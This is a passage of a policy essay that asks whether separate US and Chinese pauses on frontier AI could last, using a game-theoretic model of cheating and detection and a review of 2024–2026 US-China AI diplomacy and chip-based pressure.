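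In other ways, the model is too optimistic about keeping a pause. It assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and a 32% chance of discovery still lets about two in three cheaters succeed. To detect nine in ten cheaters before they caught up, the discovery rate would have to be about 0.19 a month even at the start. By Gan's figures, achieving that rate would cost more than three times what either country gains from pausing.

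Restarting might also be too dangerous to be a believable threat. The invented payoffs are based on a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race, but the risk in Gan's simulation is 80%. At the higher figure, a government that discovered cheating at the start would rather stay paused than join the race, so the prospect of being discovered wouldn't deter cheating. Safety research would make the threat believable after about six months, but the pause would then be worth keeping only until month 10.4.

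Whether separate rules last depends more on the incentive to cheat at the start than on how much time passes. Without inspectors, the discovery rate depends on each country's intelligence agencies. If it is below 0.032 a month, a country gains by cheating from the first day. Separate rules would be much more likely to last in the milder version of the two-player example, where each country prefers pausing together to racing alone. Neither would then want to cheat, and the rules could last as long as each country remained confident that the other would keep pausing.

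### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but not about stopping it. They held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as the newsletter Sinocism's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* recounts. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) said the meeting there made discussion of AI more pragmatic.

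Before the next summit, in September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) observed that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda. Campbell's *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026) considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely, but saw a chance for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks, which is roughly what happened. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments would create an AI safety channel and keep working on tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods. According to the White House, China also agreed to buy at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. A coal purchase is much easier to define and count than a limit on AI, which may be partly why the governments could agree on a figure.

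The channel between Washington and Beijing does not restrict AI development, but it could help separate rules last. If American analysts saw a Chinese data center using a suspicious amount of power, Washington could ask about it before ordering its own labs to restart, though Beijing might not answer honestly.

China has shown little interest in pausing, and its Foreign Ministry and state media have been hostile to calls for a slowdown. Euronews pointed out in July that China was closing the gap with the United States, and that countries that are catching up don't typically agree to slow down.

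Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times described the two leaders as close but still in dispute over trade and technology. Their understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions does not limit AI training. By early December, neither government had announced a halt to frontier development, so there were no separate rules to show whether such rules would last without an agreement.

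Some experts prefer limited talks. In *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander recommend exchanges on testing and risk assessment, without binding commitments or synchronized policies. The Sinocism proposal calls for quarterly meetings in a neutral country and for each side to notify the other of AI incidents. These contacts might make a later pause easier to check, but they wouldn't produce one by themselves.

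### Using pressure to get a deal

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The most obvious target is China's supply of computing power, since its labs depend on American chips and rent more of them abroad. The United States would offer to ease the restrictions, or not impose them, if China agreed to pace its labs.

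In the two-player example, such a threat makes racing less attractive to China. If racing alone would otherwise be China's best outcome, a large enough penalty could make pausing together better. The threat also gives China a reason to negotiate now, while it still needs foreign chips.

But the penalty falls only on China. The United States would also have to want the joint pause, and Trump has said he won't slow down. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that Washington would hold back China's AI industry anyway and keep its own labs running.

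China can retaliate too, as it did when it restricted rare earth exports in 2025. A new fight over chips could make the trade truce harder to extend in January. Repeated threats would also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would weaken later threats.

Gan's model also suggests that pressure that leaves China further behind could make an agreement easier to police but less attractive to keep. Slowing the follower's progress gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. For example, halving the growth in the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. But if the leader expects 55% of the strategic control after a race, rather than half, the follower gains less from pausing and has more reason to cheat. The pause then stops being worth keeping after month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. This fits with Salib and Goldstein's point about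 permanent second place, and a deal would probably have to offer China something besides relief from threats.

Others doubt that Beijing would sign an agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that China is far less likely to accept limits on its AI development than it was to accept the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist who favors a deal describes reminding someone in Beijing how long the Americans and Soviets took to build nuclear cooperation, and being told, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

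In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) thinks the strongest pressure on AI companies comes from each other, though they often cite China as the reason they can't slow down. If that is right, a deal with China would remove that excuse but not their main motive for racing, and American labs would still need a law to hold them back.

The Council on Foreign Relations also notes that American and Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that China's leaders have had no comparable scare over AI. An agreement may have to wait for such a scare. But the nuclear test moratorium, which consisted entirely of separate promises, began four years before the crisis.
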